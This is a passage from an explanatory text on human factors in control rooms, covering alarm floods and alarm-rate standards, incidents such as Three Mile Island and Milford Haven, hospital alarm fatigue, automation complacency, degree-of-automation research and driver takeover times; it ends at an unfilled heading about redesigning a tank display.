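If nobody repairs the leak and the tank starts to empty after the fiftieth hour, a low-level alarm sounds, followed by a second alarm at a lower limit. The pump that feeds the process begins to draw in air, which sets off a low-pressure alarm. It then trips (shuts itself down), which sets off another alarm. The standby pump starts, draws in air too and adds the same two alarms. If the water cools six vessels, each with alarms on flow, temperature and pressure, another 18 may follow within minutes. The operator would then have 24 correct alarms, all caused by one leak.

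Each alarm would be useful if its own fault occurred alone, and designers usually justify it on that basis. When many alarms go off together, they mostly repeat the same information, and the first one, which is closest to the cause, may have scrolled off the screen.

A single faulty or badly adjusted alarm can also sound repeatedly. If the low-level limit is 40 per cent and ripples move the reading between 39.8 and 40.2, the alarm will switch on and off with every ripple. Engineers call this chattering and can stop it with a deadband, which here might keep the alarm on until the level rises above 41 per cent.

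### The limits and where they came from

Three documents set the usual limits on alarm rates. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body. ISA-18.2 is the American standard from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682 is the international standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted from it. Drawing on the first two, IChemE Safety Centre gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Its main limits for one operator's console are:

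| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms active for over a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

These figures come from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the second edition of IEC 62682, made only minor technical changes to the first. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), classes alarm systems as robust, stable, reactive or overloaded. Sources differ on EEMUA's limit for a plant upset. IChemE Safety Centre cites 20 alarms in ten minutes from the 2013 edition, while ABB, which sells control systems, gives fewer than ten in the first ten minutes.

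EEMUA based its first edition, in 1999, largely on a report that Bransby and Jenkinson had written for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Its numbers are therefore closer to industrial judgement than to a measured limit of human attention. IChemE Safety Centre explains the target of one alarm in ten minutes by assuming that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. If that took the operator's full attention, one alarm every ten minutes would mean 100 per cent utilisation, and the backlog in the queueing model would grow without limit. The target makes sense only if the operator is free for most of the ten minutes while waiting for the process to respond.

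At the flood limit of ten alarms in ten minutes, an operator has an average of one minute for each alarm. That is enough time to read the alarm and perhaps make a routine correction, but hardly enough to diagnose each fault if the ten are unrelated. An operator may therefore be overloaded well before the alarm rate reaches the flood limit.

An average alarm rate can hide a flood. A plant with 144 alarms in one ten-minute period and none for the rest of the day averages one alarm per ten minutes, which meets the target. The standards therefore also limit the peak rate and the time in flood. The target of 1 per cent of time in flood still allows about seven hours of flood a month.

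### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed seconds later but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the Commission that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel". The printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed.

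The operators could not see that the valve was open. A light on the panel showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Some other key indicators were on the back of the panel. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building, but the crew did not recognise this clear sign of a leak. They also saw high temperatures in the pipe below the relief valve and attributed them to heat left over from its earlier opening. They believed the system had too much water, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had not reduced the flow.

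The flood of alarms made the situation harder to understand, but it cannot explain the whole accident, because it was worst in the first minutes and the misunderstanding lasted for hours. The operators had noticed several of the right clues but misinterpreted them. The misleading light and their poor training contributed to this failure of level 2 awareness. Fewer alarms might have made the high water in the sump stand out, but the crew would still have needed to connect it with a valve they believed was closed.

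### Milford Haven

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 followed about five hours of disturbance that began with an electrical storm. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve was shut although the control system indicated it was open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not leave, so the vessel overfilled. The liquid then passed into the system that burns off waste gas, where a corroded pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

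HSE's investigators found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even with the alarms split evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds per alarm. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, most of the plant's 2,040 alarms were high priority, although many were only informative, so the operators could not pick out the safety-critical ones.

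The control panel also lacked an overview of the process. As with the tank's two flow meters, comparing what went into the vessel with what came out would have exposed the blocked outlet. Responding to alarms took up the time the operators needed to make that comparison, and no display showed it. This is stronger evidence against the alarm system than Three Mile Island provides, because the flood of alarms continued up to the explosion. But HSE also blamed poor maintenance, unassessed modifications to the plant, and the decision to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

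Operators can also learn to ignore alarms that come at a much lower rate. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day, or only two or three times every ten minutes. That rate is slightly above the boundary for poor performance. During one incident, there were 8,500 alarms, at 12 a minute.

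### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

When a detector looks for something rare, most of its alarms will be false, even if it is very accurate. This problem is different from an alarm flood, in which every alarm may be correct.

Suppose a hazard is present in one of every 1,000 checks. The detector catches 99 per cent of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks without one. In 100,000 checks, these are the expected results:

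| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 |

The share of alarms that are real is 99 ÷ (99 + 999), or about 9 per cent. The detector is right in 99 per cent of its checks, but the operator hears only the alarms, and about ten out of eleven of those are false.

Designers can reduce false alarms by setting the detector to require more evidence, which in signal detection theory is called raising the criterion. If the evidence follows the normal curves used in that theory, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent raises the share of hazards missed from 1 to about 6 per cent. Nearly half of the alarms are then real. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is and on what operators do when most alarms are false.

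Requiring two detectors to agree also raises the share of real alarms. If both have the original accuracy and make errors independently, together they catch 98 per cent of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, and 91 per cent of their alarms are real. But independence is hard to achieve, since two sensors on the same pipe may fail for the same reason.

### How people respond to false alarms and misses

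People respond less often to alarms they have found unreliable. In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people alarms of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the percentage of alarms that were true. Someone who did the same with the detector above, and had no other way to tell real alarms from false ones, would act on only about 9 per cent of the hazards it detected.

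Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is attending to other work while it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley studied both in 2007 with people who tracked a moving target while monitoring a system with an imperfect alarm. As expected, misses mainly reduced reliance, because an operator who knows that the detector misses hazards has to keep checking the raw readings. False alarms were expected to reduce mainly compliance, but they reduced both, apparently because people who had learned to distrust the alarm also distrusted its silence. False alarms also harmed overall performance more than misses did.

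In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies of automated aids and estimated that an aid correct less than about 70 per cent of the time was worse than no aid. That figure counts all of an aid's judgements, including its correct silences, so a detector of rare events that is 99 per cent accurate can be well above the threshold even though most of its alarms are false. A designer who quotes only overall accuracy can therefore conceal how many of the alarms are false.

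Professionals who can check an alarm against other evidence may cope better with false alarms. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Although 47 per cent were false, the researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded to them later. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. Unlike a nurse who is in a different room from the patient, they could see the traffic for themselves. Their alerts were also true much more often than those of the detector in the example.

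### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff who hear many alarms that need no action may come to ignore alarms or respond late, which is called alarm fatigue. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) cites a finding by Bonafide and colleagues that only 10 to 20 per cent of clinical alarms require intervention. The rest include technically correct alarms, such as those that sound when a patient's heart rate briefly crosses a limit and returns to normal.

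These counts measure the burden on staff. Evidence of harm to patients comes mainly from incident reports. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recorded 98 serious alarm-related events between 2009 and 2012, 80 of them fatal. The US Food and Drug Administration counted 566 alarm-related deaths from 2005 to 2010.

Neither figure estimates deaths from alarm fatigue. Hospitals do not report every event, so there could be more alarm-related deaths than the figures show. But "alarm-related" also covers alarms that staff could not hear, had set wrongly or had switched off. In another analysis that Shah and Senapati cite, human errors such as letting batteries run out, connecting leads badly and failing to communicate accounted for 47 per cent of reported monitoring incidents. Reducing nuisance alarms would not fix problems such as a dead battery.

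Studies that film nurses at work give better evidence of fatigue itself. In a children's hospital in 2015, Bonafide and colleagues found that 87 per cent of alarms in intensive care, and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward, needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had received more of these unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but nurses who had received more alarms may also have been busier. In a larger study by the same group in 2017, ward nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond to an alarm, but only about one minute when it signalled a possibly lethal heart rhythm. They were evidently choosing which alarms to answer, which is sensible as long as urgent alarms sound different and are usually correct.

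Shah and Senapati describe alarm fatigue as a decline in vigilance. Unlike the decline Mackworth measured, it depends on what people have learned about the alarms as well as how long they have been watching. A half-hour break restored detection in Mackworth's observers, but it would not give a nurse any more reason to expect the next alarm to be real.

### Removing and delaying alarms

Plants usually begin by fixing "bad actors", the few alarms that sound most often. The IChemE Safety Centre's target is for the ten most frequent alarms to make up less than 1 per cent of the total, and it rates a share above 5 per cent as poor. Before changing anything, engineers can replay the past month's alarms with the proposed settings to see how many would have sounded.

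This lowers the average rate, but it may do little for floods. A chattering level switch sounds mostly while the plant is stable. The 24 alarms from the emptying tank may each occur only once in ten years, so they would never appear on a list of bad actors. To reduce floods, engineers have to review every alarm and remove those that call for no separate action. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that following EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and that companies struggle to do this without harming operators' situation awareness. Some operators use alarms to follow what the plant is doing, and they would need another source of that information.

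Hospitals have greatly reduced the number of alarms. In 2014 Whalen and colleagues reported that changing the alarm settings on a cardiac ward in Boston cut audible alarms by 89 per cent, with no reported harm to patients. The study had no control group and could not rule out rare harm. As a rule of thumb, if none of 1,000 patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as three in 1,000. Shah and Senapati warn that customised alarm limits can also lead to too few alarms.

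A short delay before an alarm sounds removes alarms that would clear by themselves. Görges and colleagues recorded alarms in an intensive care unit in 2009 and calculated that a 19-second delay would have eliminated 67 per cent of those that staff ignored or that had no effect on care. The estimate comes from recordings, so it does not show that nurses would have answered the remaining alarms sooner. A 19-second delay is harmless when a sensor comes loose but could matter after a cardiac arrest, so the delay must depend on the type of alarm.

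Hospitals can also stop monitoring patients who do not need it. Shah and Senapati report that a substantial proportion of patients on heart monitors do not meet the medical criteria for monitoring. Leaving these patients out raises the share of alarms that are real. If the hazard in the earlier example were present in one check in 100 instead of one in 1,000, half of that detector's alarms would be real.

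Randomised evidence is less encouraging. In a 2018 trial, Bonafide and colleagues had staff on some hospital units use their daily safety meetings to discuss the patients with the most alarms. Alarms fell for the patients they discussed, but not detectably for the units as a whole.

### Priorities, suppression and grouping

Priorities tell operators which alarm to handle first. The standards suggest making about 80 per cent of alarms low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. If the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had followed this pattern, about 14 would have been high priority. That is far more manageable, but 14 alarms in 11 minutes would still count as a flood, so priorities alone would not have been enough.

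Suppression by plant state hides alarms that are normal in the current conditions, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that the operator has stopped. This addresses floods more directly, because it can silence dozens of predictable alarms after a single event such as a reactor shutdown. However, the suppression logic must be based on the true state of the plant. At Three Mile Island, logic that treated the relief valve as closed once the control system had signaled it to close might have hidden the alarms that pointed to an open valve.

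In a simulator study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and colleagues (2000) tested whether alarm processing helps operators. Six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators each completed 16 trials with different alarm displays and amounts of alarm reduction. The operators clearly preferred some designs, but the designs made little consistent difference to how well they controlled the plant. With only six crews, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The crews may also have compensated by relying on other displays, as experienced operators often do when alarms become useless.

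Grouping by cause would replace the tank's 24 alarms with one message about low water supply, with the details available underneath. Engineers can write rules for faults they foresee, or have software compare a new alarm flood with past ones. In 2013 Cheng, Izadi and Chen adapted an algorithm that biologists use to find similar stretches in two genetic sequences. Their version aligns two lists of alarms, allows for extra or missing ones, and tolerates changes in order when alarms arrive close together. If the current flood resembles one that a pump failure caused last year, the software can suggest the same cause.

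Researchers usually judge these methods by how often they correctly match recorded or simulated alarm floods. Only tests with people can show whether operators then diagnose faults sooner. A match also requires a similar earlier flood, and the crew at Three Mile Island said they had never seen that combination of events in the plant or in training. For an unfamiliar fault, the closest match might be wrong but convincing, and the operator would have little opportunity to check it.

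## How automation changes what operators attend to and know

Software that identifies the likely cause of an alarm flood takes over part of the operator's diagnosis. Other automation also carries out the response. An operator who has lost track of a process because automation has been running it is "out of the loop". This often does no harm until the automation fails and the operator has to do the task by hand. Return-to-manual performance is how quickly and accurately the operator then does the task.

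Operators can lose track of an automated process in three ways. They may look at it less because the automation seems to be handling it. They may look just as often but understand less because they no longer make the decisions. Or the displays may leave out what the automation is doing, so that even an attentive operator cannot follow it. A reminder to check the leaking tank's valve would help an operator who had stopped looking, but not one who can see that the valve is 60 per cent open and does not know why the controller opened it that far.

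### Looking less

Researchers call it complacency when people check automation too little and miss its failures. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three tasks at once on a simple flight simulator. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand. In the third task, automation monitored four gauges and corrected most malfunctions, and the participants had ten seconds to catch the ones it missed.

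Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For a quarter of the participants, the automation caught 14 of them (87.5 per cent) in every block, and for another quarter it caught nine (56 per cent). For the other half, it alternated between these two rates from block to block. From the second block onwards, participants with alternating automation detected significantly more of the malfunctions it missed than participants with constant automation did. After the fourth block, they detected more than 80 per cent, while the others' detection rate stayed low.

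In the constant groups, people whose automation missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes did no better than those whose automation missed two, even though they had plenty of evidence that it needed watching. The researchers suggested that people form a fixed view of a machine early on if its behaviour never varies. When the automation shut down completely for the last 20 minutes, the constant groups improved but did not catch up.

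Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, added an experiment in which participants only had to monitor the gauges. Participants detected the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. In these experiments, complacency therefore occurred only when other tasks competed for attention.

A simple calculation shows how sensitive detection is to the timing of looks. If a fault lasts ten seconds and the operator checks the gauges at regular intervals, the chance of a look falling within the fault is

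chance of detection = 10 ÷ seconds between looks

An operator who checks every 12 seconds will catch about 83 per cent of the failures, and one who checks every 30 seconds will catch a third, so an operator can miss most failures while still checking the automation.

It is harder to say whether these people looked at the gauges too seldom, because the researchers had told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel, which meant neglecting the gauges to some extent. But everyone received the same instructions, and those who missed more failures did no better at the other two tasks, so they gained nothing measurable from looking away. The experiment is less informative about very reliable automation, because even its better automation failed 12 times an hour, whereas an airline pilot may go years without seeing a particular system fail.

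Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They linked it to automation bias, in which people miss a problem because an aid didn't alert them to it, or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. They argued that both depend largely on where people's attention goes. The word "complacency" is therefore slightly misleading, since it suggests a careless attitude when the operator may be busy with something else.

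### Understanding less

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested how letting a computer make decisions affects people's understanding. Participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or choose an action. The experimenters varied how much control participants kept, from making every decision themselves to leaving every decision to the program. They measured participants' situation awareness and then made the expert system fail.

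People who had worked with more automation had lower situation awareness and took longer to make decisions after the failure. Keeping some control reduced the loss. Understanding (level 2) declined while perception of the basic facts (level 1) held up, so the participants had evidently not just stopped looking. Workload ratings did not differ reliably between conditions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who choose a route themselves must work out what the information means for the choice, a step they can skip when they watch a program choose.

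This fits the well-established finding that people remember things they have produced themselves better than things they have only read, and Bainbridge's observation that manual operators remember their own predictions and decisions. The awareness scores and the slow decisions occurred together, but this does not prove that one caused the other. Both could result from less practice at deciding.

A short spell of automation may do little harm. In a companion experiment to their complacency study, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three flight tasks for ten minutes at a time, then returned it to the participants. Their performance was not reliably worse afterwards than before. But they had just practised the task and knew they would get it back, and each group had only six people.

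### Displays that hide the automation's work

Automation often changes the information operators receive as well as the work they do. The leaking tank, whose controller hides the fall in level, is an extreme case. A milder one is the thrust levers on Airbus airliners, which stay still while the automation changes engine power. Pilots can read the power on a display, but they lose the lever movement, which they could have seen or felt without checking for it.

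SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, lists system complexity, poor mental models and changes to displays among the causes of the out-of-the-loop problem. One of its examples is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The same knob sets both values, and the active mode determines whether the number is an angle or a rate of descent. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses slightly less than 900 feet a minute, so the error would have made the aircraft descend nearly four times as fast as intended.

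Any of the three problems could explain why pilots in the 747 simulator looked at a wrong mode label and did nothing. Experiments that compare "more" with "less" automation usually change all three at once, so their results are hard to trace to one cause.

### Degree of automation

Researchers compare kinds of automation by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the leaking tank, automation might highlight the valve's position (gathering), compare the two flow meters and report a leak (analysing), recommend isolating a section of pipe (choosing), or close the isolating valves itself (carrying out). Automation can also do more or less within a stage. For example, it might list several possible repairs, recommend one, or proceed with one unless the operator objects.

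The degree of automation rises as automation covers later stages, covers more stages, or does more within each. These criteria give a rough order but do not measure the degree. For example, there is no agreed way to tell whether a system that analyses information fully but recommends nothing has a higher degree of automation than one that analyses only a little but recommends an action.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two other colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected that more automation would improve performance while it worked but make performance worse when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

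Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment and treated any two that did not differ significantly as tied. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no overall tendency.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
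|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of these results. Of the nine studies of return-to-manual performance, five found that it worsened with more automation, three found almost no relationship and one found that it improved. For situation awareness, five studies found that it worsened, four found no relationship and two found that it improved. The team tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. A test that allowed for either direction would give p-values of about 0.06 for return-to-manual performance and 0.10 for situation awareness, both above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The fall in workload was not significant even by the more lenient one-directional test.

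The awareness figure is also open to Billings's objection about circular explanations. Some of the 11 studies asked people about the situation, but the team also counted certain errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness.

### A boundary between analysing and choosing

The meta-analysis's most useful proposal is that the danger increases sharply when automation goes beyond analysing information and starts choosing actions. In the six of 18 experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation was 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with return-to-manual performance.

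If this is right, designers of systems that people may have to take over can automate gathering and interpreting information, but should leave people some part in deciding what to do. For the tank, the system would report a leak and leave the operator to decide how to isolate it. The explanation is the one Endsley and Kiris gave, that choosing an action forces people to understand the situation.

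However, the −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. The two correlations were −0.82 and −1.00, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey worked on both experiments as well as on the meta-analysis. The ranking method also makes effects look larger than they are, because in an experiment with two conditions, any significant difference produces a correlation of 1 or −1, however small.

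*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experiment in which 30 people did a dynamic control task, with the work divided between human and computer in various ways. People recovered less well from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions. When the computer had been selecting among options, they had higher situation awareness and lower workload. Perhaps being spared the choice left them more attention for the situation. Whatever the explanation, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose awareness because they hand over the choice.

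The meta-analysis also weakened the popular advice that a medium degree of automation is best. It found no point below which more automation brought benefits without drawbacks. The right degree depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose more automation saves the equivalent of one minute on every event it handles correctly and loses the equivalent of 99 minutes on every event it gets wrong. It is beneficial overall if it fails in fewer than one event in a hundred. Designers can often estimate the benefit from normal operation, but the harm from rare failures is much harder to measure.

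### Do professionals show the same trade-off?

Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* examined the four that did not and found almost no sign of the lumberjack effect. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none of the three found that it depended on the degree of automation. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no effect either.

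They also doubted that designers can use the concept of levels of automation. Several airlines had written policies based on ranked levels and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight computer in ways that do not fit a ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found such levels useful, and nobody did.

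Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator worked through realistic procedures using a manual version and three increasingly automated versions of a computerised system. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. Neither workload nor performance during failures showed the expected effect. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

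Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their most important objection was that a valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the system guiding the crews through the procedure kept working. One would expect a more capable aid to help with a broken valve, or at least not to make things worse. A proper test would have had the aid itself fail, for example by recommending a wrong step or not telling the crew about a critical change in the plant.

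They also criticised the awareness measure, in which operators answered questions about how important various plant parameters were at that moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Such questions partly test general knowledge of the plant and, unlike SAGAT questions, don't cover the parameters' current values.

Statistical power was also a concern because the study had only eight crews in each condition. With eight crews each trying two versions of a system, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The lack of a detected effect on failures is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Low power cannot explain the rise in situation awareness, which the study did detect.

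The study faces two further objections, the first stronger than the second. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between routine and failure performance even if one existed. Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that, in their own ratings, operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. People usually overestimate their own awareness, so these ratings deserve some attention, but they are weak evidence about performance.

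The nuclear study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when automation fails. It does suggest that automation that keeps working does not necessarily make professional crews less aware of what matters in the plant. Wickens and colleagues conceded the main point of the earlier criticism, that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. The lumberjack effect is reasonably well supported for people who have learned a task in a few hours, but for professionals with years of experience it is a plausible hypothesis that hardly anyone has tested properly.

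### A larger test with air traffic

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, avoided two of these problems by using a much larger sample (204 students) and having the automation itself fail. Participants managed a simulated sector with about eight aircraft at a time for three half-hour periods. They had to accept aircraft into the sector, hand them off as they left, and keep any two from getting too close.

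Half of the students had automation that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. These students judged whether the pair would conflict and, if so, changed an altitude. The other half had automation that resolved conflicts by itself. The proposed boundary falls between these two systems. Both dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts (80 per cent) and missed the same six, which the students had to find and resolve unaided.

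Students whose automation normally resolved the conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed than students with less automation. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the five-mile separation they had to maintain. The two groups' times overlapped a good deal. If one student were picked at random from each group, the student with more automation would be slower roughly 63% of the time. The groups did not differ reliably in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, and the students with less automation more often intervened when there was no conflict.

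This is good evidence that more automation slows people's response when it fails, at least among novices, but it does not show why. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so the students could have responded later because they looked less, understood less or were out of practice at intervening. Trust was clearly higher among students with more automation, which would be consistent with their checking it less.

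The simulation also paused every three minutes for students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The odds of a student resolving the next missed conflict were 1.75 times lower when their workload rating was one point above their own average, and 1.4 times lower when their fatigue rating was. For a student who normally resolves 80 per cent of missed conflicts, that would mean resolving about 70 per cent at the higher workload and 74 per cent at the higher fatigue. These relationships did not differ detectably between the two kinds of automation.

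These results do not fit well with underload, a common explanation for poor return-to-manual performance. In one version, people who have too little to do become bored and look for something else to occupy them. In another, their capacity for attention shrinks to match the low demand, so they have less available when something goes wrong. In both versions a somewhat higher workload should help, but here it did harm, even among the students with more automation. However, the students always had aircraft to accept and hand off, so they were never as idle as someone watching a stable plant at night.

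The ratings came before the failures, so a missed conflict is less likely to have caused the high rating, but difficult traffic could still have caused both. The results also differ from those of an earlier experiment by the same group, with 102 students and the same highly automated system. That experiment found no effect of workload, and people responded more slowly after their trust increased, whereas in the new experiment rising trust went with more conflicts resolved. Such ratings therefore do not yet dependably predict an individual operator's performance.

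### Supervised driving

Millions of people now supervise automation in their own cars, at the level the engineering body SAE calls partial automation, or level 2. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving.

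Overall, mental workload did not differ between driving with the automation on and off. The average difference was 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.08 to 0.15, so any general effect is probably small. With the automation on, however, drivers looked less at the road and more at other things, by about half a standard deviation. The shift was 0.66 standard deviations for the instrument panel and 0.40 for other places off the road. Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals' preference for positive results had inflated the shift.

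The evidence that drivers also do more side tasks, such as using a phone, is weaker. The average increase was 0.28 standard deviations, but it came mainly from three simulator samples, where the increase was 0.76. In seven real-road samples it was 0.11 and not statistically significant. Studies with less precise estimates also tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some studies finding little or no effect were not published.

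Vasta and Biondi attribute drivers' wandering gaze to underload. They argue that supervising is dull, so drivers look for stimulation to bring their workload back to a comfortable level. This could explain why average workload did not change, if other activities replace the effort of steering. But average workload would also stay the same if supervising the car takes as much effort as driving it, and the studies cannot separate these explanations. Drivers rated the two modes almost equally demanding when neither condition included a side task, but rated manual driving as more demanding by 0.58 standard deviations when both did.

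Results from secondary tasks are no clearer. Drivers responded slightly more slowly to a light or vibration when the automation was engaged. This could mean that their workload was higher, but drivers also respond slowly when their attention has drifted.

Experience with automation seems to make drivers more relaxed about supervising it. In a study of 32 drivers, Naujoks and colleagues found in 2016 that those familiar with partial automation did more side tasks when it was on, but the group as a whole did not. Stapel and colleagues studied 16 drivers in 2019 and found that only those with experience of automation found automated driving less demanding than manual driving. These results are consistent with people checking less as their trust grows, although drivers who choose to buy cars with automation may differ from others to begin with.

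A glance away from the road matters more the longer it lasts. US guidelines for in-car devices treat single glances of more than two seconds as a sign of a distracting task. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels 61 metres in two seconds. Most of the studies counted glances or added up their duration without testing what drivers knew about the traffic, so the evidence that drivers looked at the road less is stronger than the evidence that they were less aware of the traffic.

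### Taking over the wheel

With level 2 automation, the driver may have to notice a problem without warning. Level 3 automation lets the driver do other things but can issue a takeover request, usually a sound and a message, when it reaches its limits. How early the request should come depends on what "taking over" includes.

Drivers can get their hands on the wheel or a foot on the brake quickly. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that this took 2.7 seconds on average, though the averages for particular situations ranged from under one second to almost 20. Some of this variation arises because people respond sooner when they have less time, so a fast response does not show that the driver was well prepared.

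Regaining awareness takes longer. In 2017 Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated videos, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each video, they placed the cars on a plan of the road and indicated how fast each was going relative to their own car. Their accuracy about the number and positions of the cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

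| What the driver needs to do | Time | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Make a first response | 2.7 seconds | 83 metres |
| Locate the surrounding cars | 7 to 12 seconds | 214 to 367 metres |
| Judge their relative speeds | 20 seconds or more | 611 metres or more |

These times are only a rough guide for real roads. The participants only had to watch, whereas a driver may first have to put down a phone and will then have to steer while looking around. But a driver who only needs to brake for a stopped lorry does not have to know where every car is. Changing lanes is more demanding, because the driver must predict whether a car approaching from behind will reach the gap first. A request that comes ten seconds before a lane closure gives most drivers time to take the wheel and find the cars around them, but perhaps not to judge how quickly one of them is approaching.

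## Displays that make a system's state easier to understand

A driver who has just taken over and wants to change lanes must judge from several glances how fast the car behind is approaching. If a display showed when that car would reach the gap, the driver could read this instead of working it out. Control room operators similarly have to remember an earlier reading, know what is normal or combine two numbers, and a good display can show them the result directly.

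### One indicator for every sensor

Control rooms and cockpits have traditionally given each sensor its own indicator. Allsop, Gray and colleagues (2017) explain in *Flying under pressure* that this practice has lasted because trained operators can combine separate readings in whatever way a situation requires, including ways the designer never foresaw. But operators have to look at each indicator in turn and combine the readings in working memory.

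Allsop and colleagues taught 16 people with no flying experience to land a simulated aircraft using five instruments. While flying, the participants also listened to a series of letters. In the easy version they pressed a button when they heard one particular letter, and in the hard version when a letter matched the one two places earlier. The hard version took up more working memory, and participants doing it moved their eyes between instruments less often and flew less accurately, even though the letters required no looking. Separate instruments therefore seem to be hardest to use when operators are already thinking hard about something else. The experiment did not include a combined display, so it does not show how much one would have helped.

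### Redesigning the tank display

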